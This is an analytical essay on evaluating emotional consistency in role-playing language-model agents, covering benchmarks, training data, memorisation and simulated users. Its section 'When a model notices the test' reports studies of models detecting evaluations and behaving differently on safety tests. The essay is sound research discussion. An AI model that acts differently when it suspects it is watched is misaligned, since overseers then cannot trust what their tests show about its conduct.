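On PELD's mix of emotions, an agent that ignored the scene and always answered "neutral" would score about 0.25 on the strict measure. With the RoleLLM prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.31, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.26, and the two Llama models scored below that baseline, at 0.22 and 0.17.

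In a check that didn't depend on the emotion labels, three graduate students compared GPT-3.5's replies with the original lines. For each pair, they split one point according to which emotion the character would be more likely to show. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.38 without a role prompt, 0.26 with RoleLLM's and 0.27 with ChatHaruhi's. This supports the finding that role prompts hurt performance, but it covers only one model, and the students may have favoured lines they remembered from the show.

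### Training on dialogue from the show

Feng and colleagues then tried to correct this by fine-tuning the smaller Llama 3 model on dialogue from *Friends*, using 40% of PELD's exchanges. They trained three versions, which placed the emotion before, with or after the reply. The model's emotional consistency under the RoleLLM prompt rose from 0.408 to between 0.454 and 0.499, which is higher than GPT-4o's score with the same prompt. Its emotional transitions also moved closer to those of the characters. However, all three versions made the six friends too similar to one another.

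Giving a model examples helped less. On 192 test items, the team inserted as many as three rounds of dialogue from the show before the line that GPT-3.5 had to answer. Emotional consistency rose from 0.410 to 0.445 with one role prompt and from 0.375 to 0.418 with the other.

These gains are weaker evidence for human-written dialogue than they appear. The training and test exchanges share the same characters and source of labels, so the model could improve by learning how often *Friends* characters receive each label. PELD's exchanges also overlap. Only 10,468 of their 19,530 lines are distinct, and a line in a test exchange may also occur in a training exchange. Most importantly, the researchers never trained a model on synthetic dialogue for comparison, so their result shows only that training on *Friends* improves performance on a *Friends* test.

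### Newer models in Chinese drama

MERRY avoids part of this problem by testing on series that are not in its training set. Its test has 1,690 replies by 18 characters. Wang and colleagues ran it on three commercial models (GPT-5-chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5) and two small open ones (Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6). Each model played the characters given a profile, a summary of the story so far, both, or neither.

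Exact emotional matching ranged only from 0.241 for Qwen to 0.279 for Gemini when the models had both kinds of information. MiniCPM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.264, above GPT-5-chat's 0.251. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to sound, because GPT-5-chat and Doubao received written descriptions of the other speaker's voice instead of the audio. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen also received the audio and scored lowest.

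In MERRY, all five models matched the characters' exact emotions more often with the profile and story than with neither, and Gemini's score rose from 0.248 to 0.279. This doesn't necessarily contradict EmoCharacter, because the two studies make different comparisons. EmoCharacter compares an agent that plays a character with a model that isn't playing anyone. In MERRY, the model always plays the character, and only the amount of information changes. A model may lose some accuracy when it starts to act and then recover part of it when it learns more about the role.

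Profiles on their own raised exact-match scores in all five models but slightly lowered lenient-match scores in the three commercial ones. Gemini's lenient score, for example, fell from 0.588 to 0.579.

The same models scored very well on role consistency, which MERRY's judges mark out of 5. GPT-5-chat averaged 4.86 for the character's experiences, 4.74 for characteristics and 4.89 for relationships. So a model can choose a different emotion from the script on most lines and still convince a judge that it is in character. Emotion may be the harder skill, but many of the emotions that differed from the script may also have suited the character.

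### Too cheerful, or too blunt

Wang and colleagues measured precision and recall for each emotion. For happiness, recall is the share of the character's happy lines on which the agent was also happy, and precision is the share of the agent's happy replies for which the character's scripted line was also happy. The models had high recall and low precision for happiness, gratitude and relaxation, which means they expressed these emotions too often.

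The models did the same with anger, sadness and worry, so they weren't only too cheerful. They tended to replace subtle negative emotions with blunt ones. A character who had merely lost her energy and motivation, which CPED labels as depressed, might become grief-stricken. The models had low recall and low precision on fear, disgust, depression and astonishment.

By contrast, the models seldom used neutral, but were usually right when they did. In EmoCharacter, however, role-playing agents leaned towards neutral and positive emotions. The format may explain the difference, because MERRY requires a facial expression, a body movement and a tone of voice with every reply. A model that has to describe Lena's face each time she speaks will probably show her feeling something.

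One of MERRY's examples is Andy, a rational and pessimistic character in the series *Ode to Joy*, whose emotions usually move towards neutral or negative. Without her profile, GPT-5-chat moved her towards positive emotions. Adding the profile reduced this tendency but didn't remove it. Wang and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues, attribute the positive bias to training on human feedback. Neither team compared a model before and after such training, so this remains a plausible guess.

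*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models played egoists and villains less faithfully than good characters. It tested the models on 800 characters from CoSER's novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. Model judges deducted points for behaviour that conflicted with a character's listed traits. Average fidelity was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

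Scores fell most between flawed characters and selfish ones, who were not yet outright villains. The models often replaced scheming with open aggression, much as MERRY's models replaced low mood with grief. The score is based on a list of traits, so a mismatch with one scripted line can't explain the result. However, the judges were also language models and may recognize only a narrow range of manipulative speech.

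### Does synthetic training data lower emotional consistency?

The MERRY paper claims that training on synthetic data tends to lower emotional consistency, while training on "real-world" data raises it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned MiniCPM-o 2.6 separately on two synthetic datasets and on MERRY-Data, which adds model-written descriptions to television dialogue. They then tested each version on MERRY.

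| Measure | Better if | Untrained | OmniCharacter (synthetic) | MMRole (synthetic) | MERRY-Data (television) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact emotion match | higher | 0.264 | 0.256 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Lenient emotion match | higher | 0.536 | 0.534 | 0.517 | 0.541 |
| Distribution divergence between turns | lower | 0.398 | 0.416 | 0.402 | 0.412 |
| Distribution divergence within a reply | lower | 0.381 | 0.365 | 0.388 | 0.379 |
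| Character discrepancy between turns | near 0 | −0.017 | −0.001 | −0.061 | −0.021 |
| Character discrepancy within a reply | near 0 | −0.002 | −0.005 | 0.016 | −0.024 |
| Match between face, body, voice and whole reply | higher | 0.586 | 0.491 | 0.550 | 0.934 |
| Uncertainty of the emotion panel | lower | 0.612 | 0.683 | 0.539 | 0.257 |
| Experiences (out of 5) | higher | 4.026 | 4.205 | 4.267 | 4.357 |
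| Characteristics (out of 5) | higher | 4.117 | 4.276 | 4.274 | 4.167 |
| Relationships (out of 5) | higher | 4.170 | 4.472 | 4.417 | 4.305 |

The results only partly support the claim. Training on MERRY-Data gave the highest exact-matching score, but training on MMRole also raised the score, from 0.264 to 0.275, while OmniCharacter lowered it by 0.008. With 1,690 test replies, chance could move such a score by about 0.01, and the paper reports no margins of error or repeated training runs. On lenient matching, the model trained on MERRY-Data beat the untrained model by only 0.005.

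Neither kind of data comes out ahead in the transition tables. All three datasets moved the model further from the characters' turn-to-turn changes, and MERRY-Data did so more than MMRole. Within replies, the model trained on OmniCharacter came closest to the characters. Wang and colleagues count increases in divergence and discrepancy against the synthetic datasets, but MERRY-Data also increased three of these four measures. They acknowledge that its results here are disappointing and suggest that the model struggled because the training set has so many characters (239).

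MERRY-Data's most impressive gains are on the two measures that don't compare the agent with the character. The match between the emotions in the face, the body, the voice and the reply as a whole rose from 0.586 to 0.934, and the panel's uncertainty fell by more than half. An agent that played Lena as happy on the night the van disappeared would score very well on both, provided its face, body and voice also expressed happiness.

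The way the team built MERRY-Data probably explains much of this. Models flagged descriptions of faces, bodies and voices that didn't match the emotion label, so the corrected examples tend to show the same emotion in all three. The synthetic datasets have no such descriptions of faces and bodies. The trained model may simply have learned to make the descriptions match, which it could have learned equally well from invented dialogue in the same format.

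All three datasets improved role consistency. The synthetic ones helped more with characteristics and relationships, while MERRY-Data helped more with experiences. Wang and colleagues accept that synthetic data can improve role consistency quickly.

### Realism or familiarity

MERRY-Data has a large advantage unrelated to realism, because its training dialogues and its test both come from the CPED collection and share a language, a list of 13 emotions, a group of annotators and an output format. The test uses different series, which stops the model from memorising the characters, but the model can still learn how people argue in Chinese family drama or how CPED's annotators distinguish worry from fear.

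The synthetic datasets differ from the test in many ways. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) took the characters for *OmniCharacter* from the video game *Genshin Impact*, half Chinese and half English, and had two language models talk to each other for an average of 15 turns. Most characters in Dai and colleagues' image-based MMRole are English, and its training set is much larger than MERRY-Data's, with 85,456 samples against 23,817. A model trained to comment on photographs as an English wizard might handle a quarrel in a Beijing flat less convincingly, whether a person or a language model wrote its training lines.

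With only one base model, it is hard to know whether even these results would hold for others. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt it in *BEYOND DIALOGUE*. They trained two models, Qwen2 and Mistral Nemo, on dialogue from 123 novels and scripts, mixed with ordinary chat. GPT-4o then talked to each model in newly generated scenes and judged how far the model's emotions were from those the scene called for.

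With human-written dialogue, the error fell from 17.6 to 16.5 for Qwen2 but rose from 17.0 to 17.4 for Mistral. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.5, so human-written dialogue had no reliable effect in either direction. Errors were somewhat lower, at 16.1 for Qwen2 and 16.7 for Mistral, when the team edited the character profiles to fit each training dialogue. Without such editing, a profile may call a character sarcastic when the attached scene shows her being gentle, which can confuse the model. This problem can affect both scripted and synthetic data.

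### A fairer experiment

To test realism, researchers would need two training sets that differ only in who wrote the lines. They could have a language model rewrite every line of CPED's training dialogues, keeping the speakers, events, emotion labels and approximate length. The rewritten lines would have no video, so the same software would have to describe faces, bodies and voices for both versions from the text and labels alone. People would also need to check that the new lines still express the labelled emotions.

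The researchers would then make a second copy of both sets in an unfamiliar format, with a different list of emotions and no descriptions of faces or bodies. This gives four training sets:

| | MERRY's format | Unfamiliar format |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted lines | A | B |
| Rewritten lines | C | D |

Comparing A with C and B with D shows the effect of who wrote the lines, while comparing A with B and C with D shows the effect of knowing the format. The team should train several base models more than once on each set and test every model on both MERRY and M3ED, leaving out any series that the two collections share.

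If A and B beat C and D on both tests, MERRY's claim about real data would be much more convincing. If A and C do about equally well and both beat B and D, but only on MERRY, familiarity is the better explanation. I expect familiarity to account for most of the gain in the match between face, body and voice, but either explanation could hold for exact emotional matching.

### One scripted reply as the standard

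Even a perfectly controlled experiment would have a weakness, because the test treats one scripted reply as the right answer. Researchers on ordinary dialogue systems call this the one-to-many problem. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives the example of a conversation about a burglary in which the reference reply is "When was the break-in?" The reply "Was anything stolen?" is equally good but shares almost no words with the reference.

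More than one reply is often suitable. For *Towards Exploiting Background Knowledge for Building Conversation Systems* (2018), workers tried to write three suitable replies for each test item, using background material they were given. They found more than one for 78% of the items.

Comparing emotions is less strict than comparing words, because both questions about the burglary could express the same concern. But the emotion of the next line is also hard to predict from the lines before it. When Wen and colleagues built PELD, they trained a classifier to predict the emotion of the third line from the first two and the character's personality. They report a weighted F1 of 0.424, although their scores for the separate emotions imply only about 0.33. Both figures are low for a classifier trained on the same show.

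Later work on the same sitcom is consistent with this. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, found that a speaker's labelled emotion in MELD's test dialogues changed by that speaker's next line in 54% of cases. A simple forecast from the current label scored 0.66 at predicting when these changes would happen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a companion paper, *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026), they predicted the timing of changes in EmoryNLP barely better than chance.

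Part of this unpredictability is noise in the labels, particularly in EmoryNLP, whose annotators rarely agreed. The forecasting systems were also much smaller than current language models, which might predict more accurately. Still, the earlier lines leave a writer real choices about what Lena says next.

This limits how high an agent can score. Suppose that in a set of scenes, Lena's writers would make her angry half the time, worried 30% of the time and neutral 20% of the time, and the dialogue doesn't show which they chose. An agent that picked emotions in exactly these proportions would copy Lena's habits faithfully, but its expected score on the strict measure would be 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Neither EmoCharacter nor MERRY reports what a person who knows the character well would score, so we can't tell whether Gemini's 0.279 is poor or close to the limit.

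The single scripted reply is still useful for comparing agents. If one of two models matches the script clearly more often over the same 1,690 lines, the writers' arbitrary choices probably don't explain the difference, because they hurt both models and should largely cancel out over so many lines. They don't cancel out when an agent's replies differ from the script in a consistent way. If screenwriters choose a dramatic reaction where a calm one would suit the character just as well, a calm agent will lose points every time.

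Some researchers compare the agent's reply with the scripted line without requiring the two to match. In *RADE* (2023), the evaluator judges whether the reference or the new reply fits the conversation better, so a different reply can be rated higher. Feng and colleagues' graduate students similarly divided a point between the agent and the original character. Other tests require close resemblance to the original. In ActorMind, Chen and colleagues have raters give the lowest mark to speech whose emotion is completely different from the actor's, even if it would have worked in the scene.

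Another approach is to score agents without a reference. The model judge in *Sentipolis* (2026), a simulation of social life, assesses whether an emotion suits the situation and the character's traits, such as being sensitive or stoic. This would accept several of Lena's possible reactions. But the judge's instructions also pair negative situations with negative emotions and friendly ones with warmth, so a character who answers bad news with "Lovely" could easily lose marks. Without the script, the test depends on the judge's standard for normal behaviour, and Lena's behaviour is somewhat unusual.

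The most direct remedy is to collect more replies. Researchers could stop each scene before the hidden line and ask ten people who know the series, but don't remember the episode, to write what the character would say. Annotators would label the emotion in each reply, and the agent's score would be proportional to the number of those replies that share its emotion. Scoring each person against the other nine would also provide the missing human ceiling. This costs far more than reusing a script, but a few hundred scenes would be enough to find out how much of the gap between agents and characters is real.

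## What the tested model recognises: famous characters and artificial scenes

A language model's good score on recorded dialogue may come partly from memory, since its training text may include reviews of the series, fan pages about Lena or the script itself. When researchers ask people to guess Lena's next line, they can leave out anyone who remembers the episode, but they can't screen a model as easily.

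Synthetic dialogue avoids this if its characters are new, but the model may work out from the wording of a scene that no real person is talking to it, and then behave differently from how it would with a user. Either way, the score may not carry over to the situation the developer cares about.

### How memory can replace inference

Suppose Lena's series is a hit, and the profile given to the agent describes her only as proud and quick-tempered. If the agent answers Marco with dry sarcasm, it gets the same score whether it inferred the sarcasm from her pride, learned from a fan page that sarcasm is her trademark, or memorised the broadcast line. The score is also the same if the labelled dataset was in its training text and it memorised that the correct emotion is anger.

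For an official Lena chatbot, knowledge of the show is an advantage, and the test should reward it. But the score doesn't show that the model would play an unknown character equally well. A model that knows the whole series may also make mistakes, such as having Lena mention something on the eve of the wedding that she only learns two seasons later.

There is good evidence that models know a lot about films. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) gave three leading models only a film's title and year and asked questions about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 39.4% correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 40.7% and GPT 5.5 38.8%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The models did better on common discussion topics, such as symbolism, than on specific images, which suggests that much of their knowledge comes from writing about films. Some of their advantage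 over random guessing could also come from questions that can be answered without knowing the film. Asking the same questions with an invented title would measure how much.

Models can also memorise a benchmark's own files. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) describes asking ChatGPT for the first training examples of CoNLL-2003, a dataset of labelled news text that people had uploaded to GitHub several times. ChatGPT reproduced the opening lines with their labels. Models could memorise public collections of labelled television dialogue in the same way.

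Neither study tested whether a model could complete a line of television dialogue, so neither shows that models know scripts word for word. The low similarity between GPT-3.5's replies and the *Friends* script in EmoCharacter suggests that this model, at least, wasn't reciting it. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving a model part of a *Friends* scene, asking for the exact next line, and repeating this with a series first broadcast after the model was trained. Frequent exact matches on *Friends* but not on the newer series would be strong evidence of memorisation.

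### Taking away the name

In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) tested how much a character's name contributes. They replaced it throughout the prompt with a placeholder meaning "anonymous character", let the agent reply, and put the name back before scoring. They left the rest of the profile and the dialogue unchanged.

The study compared named and anonymous replies on two benchmarks. CharacterEval has 77 characters and 8,032 questions in Chinese, and a scoring model trained for the benchmark rates each reply from 1 to 5. The public part of RoleAgentBench has 54 characters from Chinese and English scripts. For this benchmark, GPT-4o mini compared the named and anonymous replies in both orders, and a reply won only if it came out ahead both times.

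The named agents won more often on RoleAgentBench. On CharacterEval the differences were small, as the average marks for character consistency show. The last three columns cover only the 43 characters listed on the Personality Database, a website where fans vote on characters' personality types.

| Model | Named (77 characters) | Name removed (77) | Name removed (43) | With the agent's own personality type (43) | With the fans' personality type (43) |
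|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | 3.254 | 3.282 | 3.289 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | 2.898 | 2.887 | 2.887 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | 2.801 | 2.975 | 2.875 |

Removing the name produced a statistically significant drop only for GPT-4o, and Llama's average rose slightly. Across the benchmark's twelve measures and all three models, 31 of 36 scores fell, though most of the changes were tiny. GPT-4o's largest drop was on whether its behaviour suited the character, from 2.839 to 2.607.

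These drops probably understate the role of memory, because the agents could often still identify their characters. In one of Peng and Chen's examples, Professor McGonagall asks Draco Malfoy about provoking Harry Potter in a flying lesson. The question mentions Potter, Quidditch and Gryffindor, so a model trained on text about the books could probably identify Malfoy without his name. Peng and Chen acknowledge that nicknames, other characters and famous traits can reveal who a character is.

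Other features of the design could make the effect look larger than it is. An agent instructed to play an anonymous character may write less naturally, regardless of what it remembers. An ordinary substitute name would have avoided this. On RoleAgentBench, the judge also saw the real name and a reference answer, and its instructions favoured replies that contained more of the character's knowledge and memories. The judge could therefore still reward facts recalled from the source, even though the agent had lost its main clue, the character's name.

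### What a personality type restores

Peng and Chen then gave the anonymous agents a four-letter Myers–Briggs personality type, such as INTJ, with an explanation of the letters. They obtained the types in three ways: from a questionnaire the agent filled in in character, from Gemini's inference based on the agent's answers to open questions, and from the types fans had assigned on the Personality Database.

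All three sources helped GPT-4o, and its own questionnaire answers helped most. Gemini gained little, and Llama's character consistency fell slightly with every source. The paper's conclusion that personality information consistently improves role-play is therefore too strong for this measure, though agents with a personality type won more of the comparisons on RoleAgentBench.

GPT-4o's gains were also uneven. With its own type, its scores rose from 2.541 to 3.337 for behaviour and from 2.020 to 2.938 for variety of expression, but fell from 3.286 to 3.092 for empathy and from 3.021 to 2.920 for accurate knowledge. In the Malfoy example, the agent with a type adds the stage direction "Scoffs, crossing his arms", and such additions may explain much of the improvement.

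The personality type probably doesn't restore the information that the character's name had supplied. An anonymous agent filling in a questionnaire has only the profile, so its answers can't add facts about the character that the profile leaves out. The answers more likely prompt the model to act on what it has already read in the profile. Peng and Chen added types only to anonymous agents, so it is unknown whether a named agent would have gained just as much.

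Big Five scores helped less, and none of their effects on CharacterEval was significant, though scores were available for only nine of its characters. Peng and Chen suggest that models have seen more online discussion of Myers–Briggs types than of Big Five scores. If so, a Myers–Briggs type also cues the model's memory, though of a kind of person rather than of one character.

Two psychology graduate students who knew the Harry Potter series compared replies for five of its characters and also preferred the agents with a type. Their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.415 on one task and 0.308 on the other. They judged the benefit of adding a type, so their preferences don't confirm the effect of removing a name.

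### Famous characters beside invented ones

Another approach is to compare known characters with characters that cannot have appeared in any model's training data. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, first released in January 2026 as *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*, did this with 211 profiles. For 109 characters from 34 well-known films, dramas and animations, the researchers had Claude summarise fan pages into a 28-field template. For the other 102, they randomly combined traits and circumstances, discarded the incoherent combinations, had a model write stories about the rest, and summarised those stories into the same template.

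Five open models played the characters, and GPT-4o graded their performances. In PersonaGym's single-turn interviews, where most averages were around 4.5, known characters scored at most 0.07 higher than invented ones. In CoSER's longer group scenes, invented characters scored 1.7 to 4.5 points higher than known ones across all five models, but only one of these differences was statistically significant. For comparison, moral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points higher than immoral ones in the same scenes.

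The researchers also swapped the basic personal details between known and invented profiles. On PersonaGym, this lowered both groups' scores by similar amounts, between 0.11 and 0.18. A loss of fame should have lowered only the known characters' scores, so the drop probably occurred because the swapped details fitted the rest of the profile badly.

This seems to contradict Peng and Chen, but the profiles here were unusually detailed. Profiles of known characters averaged about 620 words and 160 facts, and those of invented characters about 550 words and 135 facts. Memory matters less when a model has that much information, and the paper limits its finding to such detailed profiles. Memory could matter much more with a profile like PELD's, which describes Joey from *Friends* by five trait scores.

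The famous and invented characters differ in more than fame. A language model wrote the invented characters' stories, which may make those characters more typical and so easier for another language model to play. GPT-4o, the judge, was also trained on text about the famous characters, and may penalise departures from the original that it couldn't detect in an invented character. Either effect could hide an advantage the tested model gains from memorised material. Memorisation could also help far more in a test that hides a scripted line than in these two benchmarks, which score the quality of a performance.

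### When a model notices the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript's origin. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

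The models achieved an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

Some of the cues also appear in the corpus comparisons. One question was whether the interaction seemed to arise naturally, with spontaneous phrasing, an informal tone and follow-ups that respond to what came before. Synthetic role-play tends to lack these features, and the question was among the most useful for four of the six models in one comparison.

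Li and colleagues also found that how real a transcript looks depends partly on which model wrote the assistant's replies. They had six models judge one another's coding sessions, all from real use. Every judge, including those from other companies, rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the most genuine. The model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, mostly because of style. If this also holds for chat, two synthetic benchmarks could differ in apparent realism just because different models wrote the lines.

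Tests can be very easy for a model to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

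A model may also encode the difference between evaluation prompts and real ones without being asked about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models. At each model's best layer, the classifiers separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7.

This awareness appears to change behaviour, but it is harder to establish by how much. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed how models acted on safety tests by strengthening or removing the internal signal of test awareness. OpenAI says that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test a model's conduct. In Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure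 the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

### Conduct and style

These studies used exams, coding tasks, safety tests and ordinary chat, so their percentages don't apply to role-play. In role-play, even a real user who asks to talk to Lena knows that she is fictional, so an agent that recognises fiction hasn't necessarily recognised a test. To recognise a test, the agent would have to tell a simulated user from a real one.

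This could badly distort the results of a benchmark that judges conduct. Suppose a simulated user tells Lena, in neat sentences, that he has lost his income and feels hopeless. An agent that recognises a safety test may drop Lena's sarcasm and respond with great care. If a real user typed "van's gone lol. whatever", the same agent might joke about carrying the cake.

A model that suspects it is being tested has less reason to change its style than its conduct. If a test measures only whether Lena stays sarcastic, sarcasm is the right answer whether or not the model suspects a test. Williams and colleagues' results are consistent with this distinction. They found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses to tests of conduct. They detected no such reasoning in tests of ability, although the model could identify those as tests almost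 every time. However, none of these studies measured style in role-play, and an agent that suspects a test could still exaggerate its character to impress the judge.

Good and bad conduct also deserve different weight as evidence. A kind reply in an obvious test is weak evidence of kindness elsewhere. But in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend counting bad conduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that the scene is simulated. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Before counting bad conduct against a role-playing agent, the developer must check that the character didn't call for it.

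A model can also recognise scenes from recorded dialogue as artificial. EmoCharacter makes the agent name its emotion with each reply, which users of a companion app are unlikely to request, and a scene between famous characters is clearly not a customer's message. When a synthetic dataset uses famous characters, as SpeechRole does, the model may both remember the characters from training and recognise the scenes as artificial.

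### What the remedies cost

Renaming the characters is the easiest remedy because the scripted lines and human labels remain usable, but it removes very few of the clues that identify a show. To hide *Friends*, researchers would have to change the other names, the jobs, the coffee house and the catchphrases, and at some point the original labels would no longer fit the scene. A renamed test also can't measure whether an agent knows its character's history, which an official chatbot for that character needs.

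Testing on unseen shows preserves more of what makes recorded dialogue valuable, but the shows must be newer than the model's training data. MERRY's test series are older. They come from CPED, released in 2022, so the much newer models under test may have been trained on text about them. A new series also needs new annotation and stays unseen only until the next generation of models, so scores from different years would be based on different shows.

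Combining the two remedies would give a better estimate of memory than either does alone. Researchers could score agents with and without the real names on an old series and a new one:

effect of memory = (named − renamed, old series) − (named − renamed, new series)

If renaming the characters lowers the score by 0.06 on the old series and 0.02 on the new one, about 0.04 of the drop on the old series is due to memory, and the rest is due to the renaming itself. This assumes that the two series are equally easy to disguise.

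The tested model won't recognise newly written characters as long as their profiles stay out of its training data. In practice, that means keeping part of the test private, so outsiders can't check that part. If a language model writes the characters, the test loses the human writing and performance of recorded dialogue, and the scenes may be easier to recognise as artificial. A screenwriter could invent the characters instead, but each scene would cost much more.

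Starting scenes from real conversations is the best way to reduce the tested model's recognition that they are artificial. In Williams and colleagues' method, researchers cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and have the tested model write the next reply. On three measures of test awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real use. For role-play, the conversations would have to come from companion apps or similar services.

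How researchers choose the conversations matters as much as whether they are real. Williams and colleagues compared a representative sample with real messages selected because they had provoked bad behaviour before. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed substantially between models, the representative sample predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the selected messages in 7. Television datasets such as CPED are similarly selective because their builders look for emotional scenes. Across all categories, however, predictions from the representative sample were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from one model to the next.

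Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. In Williams and colleagues' tests, estimates of misbehaviour based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. The WildChat estimates still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. WildChat is therefore useful, but it is dated and overrepresents people willing to make their chats public.

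Seeded conversations have no reference label, because nobody knows what Lena should have said to that user, so a model judge or a person has to assess the reply. The earlier turns also come from an older model. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the original writer still affected how real a conversation looked after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. Many real users ask for famous characters, so seeding doesn't stop the tested model from relying on memory unless researchers leave those conversations out.

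Developers can check whether any of these remedies works by counting how often the model mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety tests with the rate in real traffic and treats a much higher rate in the tests as a sign that they are contrived. A low rate is weaker evidence that the tests seem real, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

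## Experiments with people, simulated users and fixed histories

In a benchmark built from recorded dialogue, the agent continues a conversation it took no part in. The tester presents Lena's earlier lines as the agent's own and asks for the next one. The advantage of this fixed-history evaluation is that every agent faces the same scene. But language models tend to continue in the style of the text before them, so a screenwriter's sharp lines may help a bland agent sound like Lena. With a real user, the agent would have to build on its own earlier lines instead.

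### How much the borrowed lines matter

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*. They took five real role-play conversations of more than 20 rounds each and had the character's past lines rewritten in two versions, one specific and closely responsive to the user, the other generic and repetitive. The user's messages and the plot stayed the same. Four models then wrote the character's next reply at 20 points in each conversation, and a model judge scored the replies from 1 to 5.

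| Model | After improved lines | After degraded lines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |
| Average | 4.64 | 4.30 | 0.33 |

The paper reports that, relative to the original conversations, the improved lines raised scores by about 0.21 and the degraded lines lowered them by about 0.13. However, the four models never continued the original conversations. The baseline is a single set of 100 replies with an average score of 4.43, so both figures also depend on the quality of those replies. GPT-5.1 beat the baseline even after the degraded lines. The gap of 0.33 between the two rewritten versions is a safer measure because the same models wrote both sets of replies.

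The ranking barely changed. GPT-5.1 came first and DeepSeek last under both conditions, while Claude and Gemini swapped places but were only 0.01 apart after the degraded lines. A fixed history may therefore be good enough for ranking agents whose scores are clearly different. But DeepSeek's score depended on the history almost six times as much as GPT-5.1's did, so the choice of history could determine which of several closely matched agents ranks first.

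Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the judge gave higher marks to any reply that followed good writing, by keeping the replies and swapping the histories that the judge saw. Replies written after degraded lines averaged 4.30 when the judge saw those lines, but 3.85 when it saw the improved ones. Good writing in the history made weak replies look worse, so the higher scores came from what the models wrote. The experiment used only five conversations, none from television, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a benchmark such as MERRY.

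With a fixed history, the agent's reply also has no effect on the next turn. If the agent playing Lena answers Marco's confession with a lecture, Marco's next scripted line stays the same, though a real user might change the subject or close the app.

### Letting a simulated user answer

A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of a test conversation. It writes a new message after each of the agent's replies, so the agent's own lines become part of the history. In PALATE, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, five simulators each talk to 16 agents. Each agent plays ten characters twice with each simulator, for a total of 1,600 conversations. The plot is unscripted, and a simulator can end the conversation at any point by writing a quit command.

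Using a simulated user removes the borrowed lines, but the test then depends on how realistic that user is. A user who writes long, courteous messages and never gets bored will draw different replies from an agent than one who types "ugh, today". Model-written talk also differs from people's in many measurable ways. To find out how much this matters, researchers need to have people and simulators talk to the same agent.

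### The same tasks with people and with simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared human and simulated customers on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and the agent has to carry it out in a database without breaking company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the role instead, covering each of the 165 tasks three times, and also tested 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

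They summarised the comparison in an index from 0 to 100, which has six equally weighted parts. The first four describe the customer's messages: style, how quickly the customer gives information, how the customer handles uncertainty and clarification, and signs of a reaction to errors. Each part combines several features, such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. For a feature with the value M among a simulator's messages and H among people's, the similarity is

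similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its similarity on politeness is about 48 (100 × 30.6 / 64.3).

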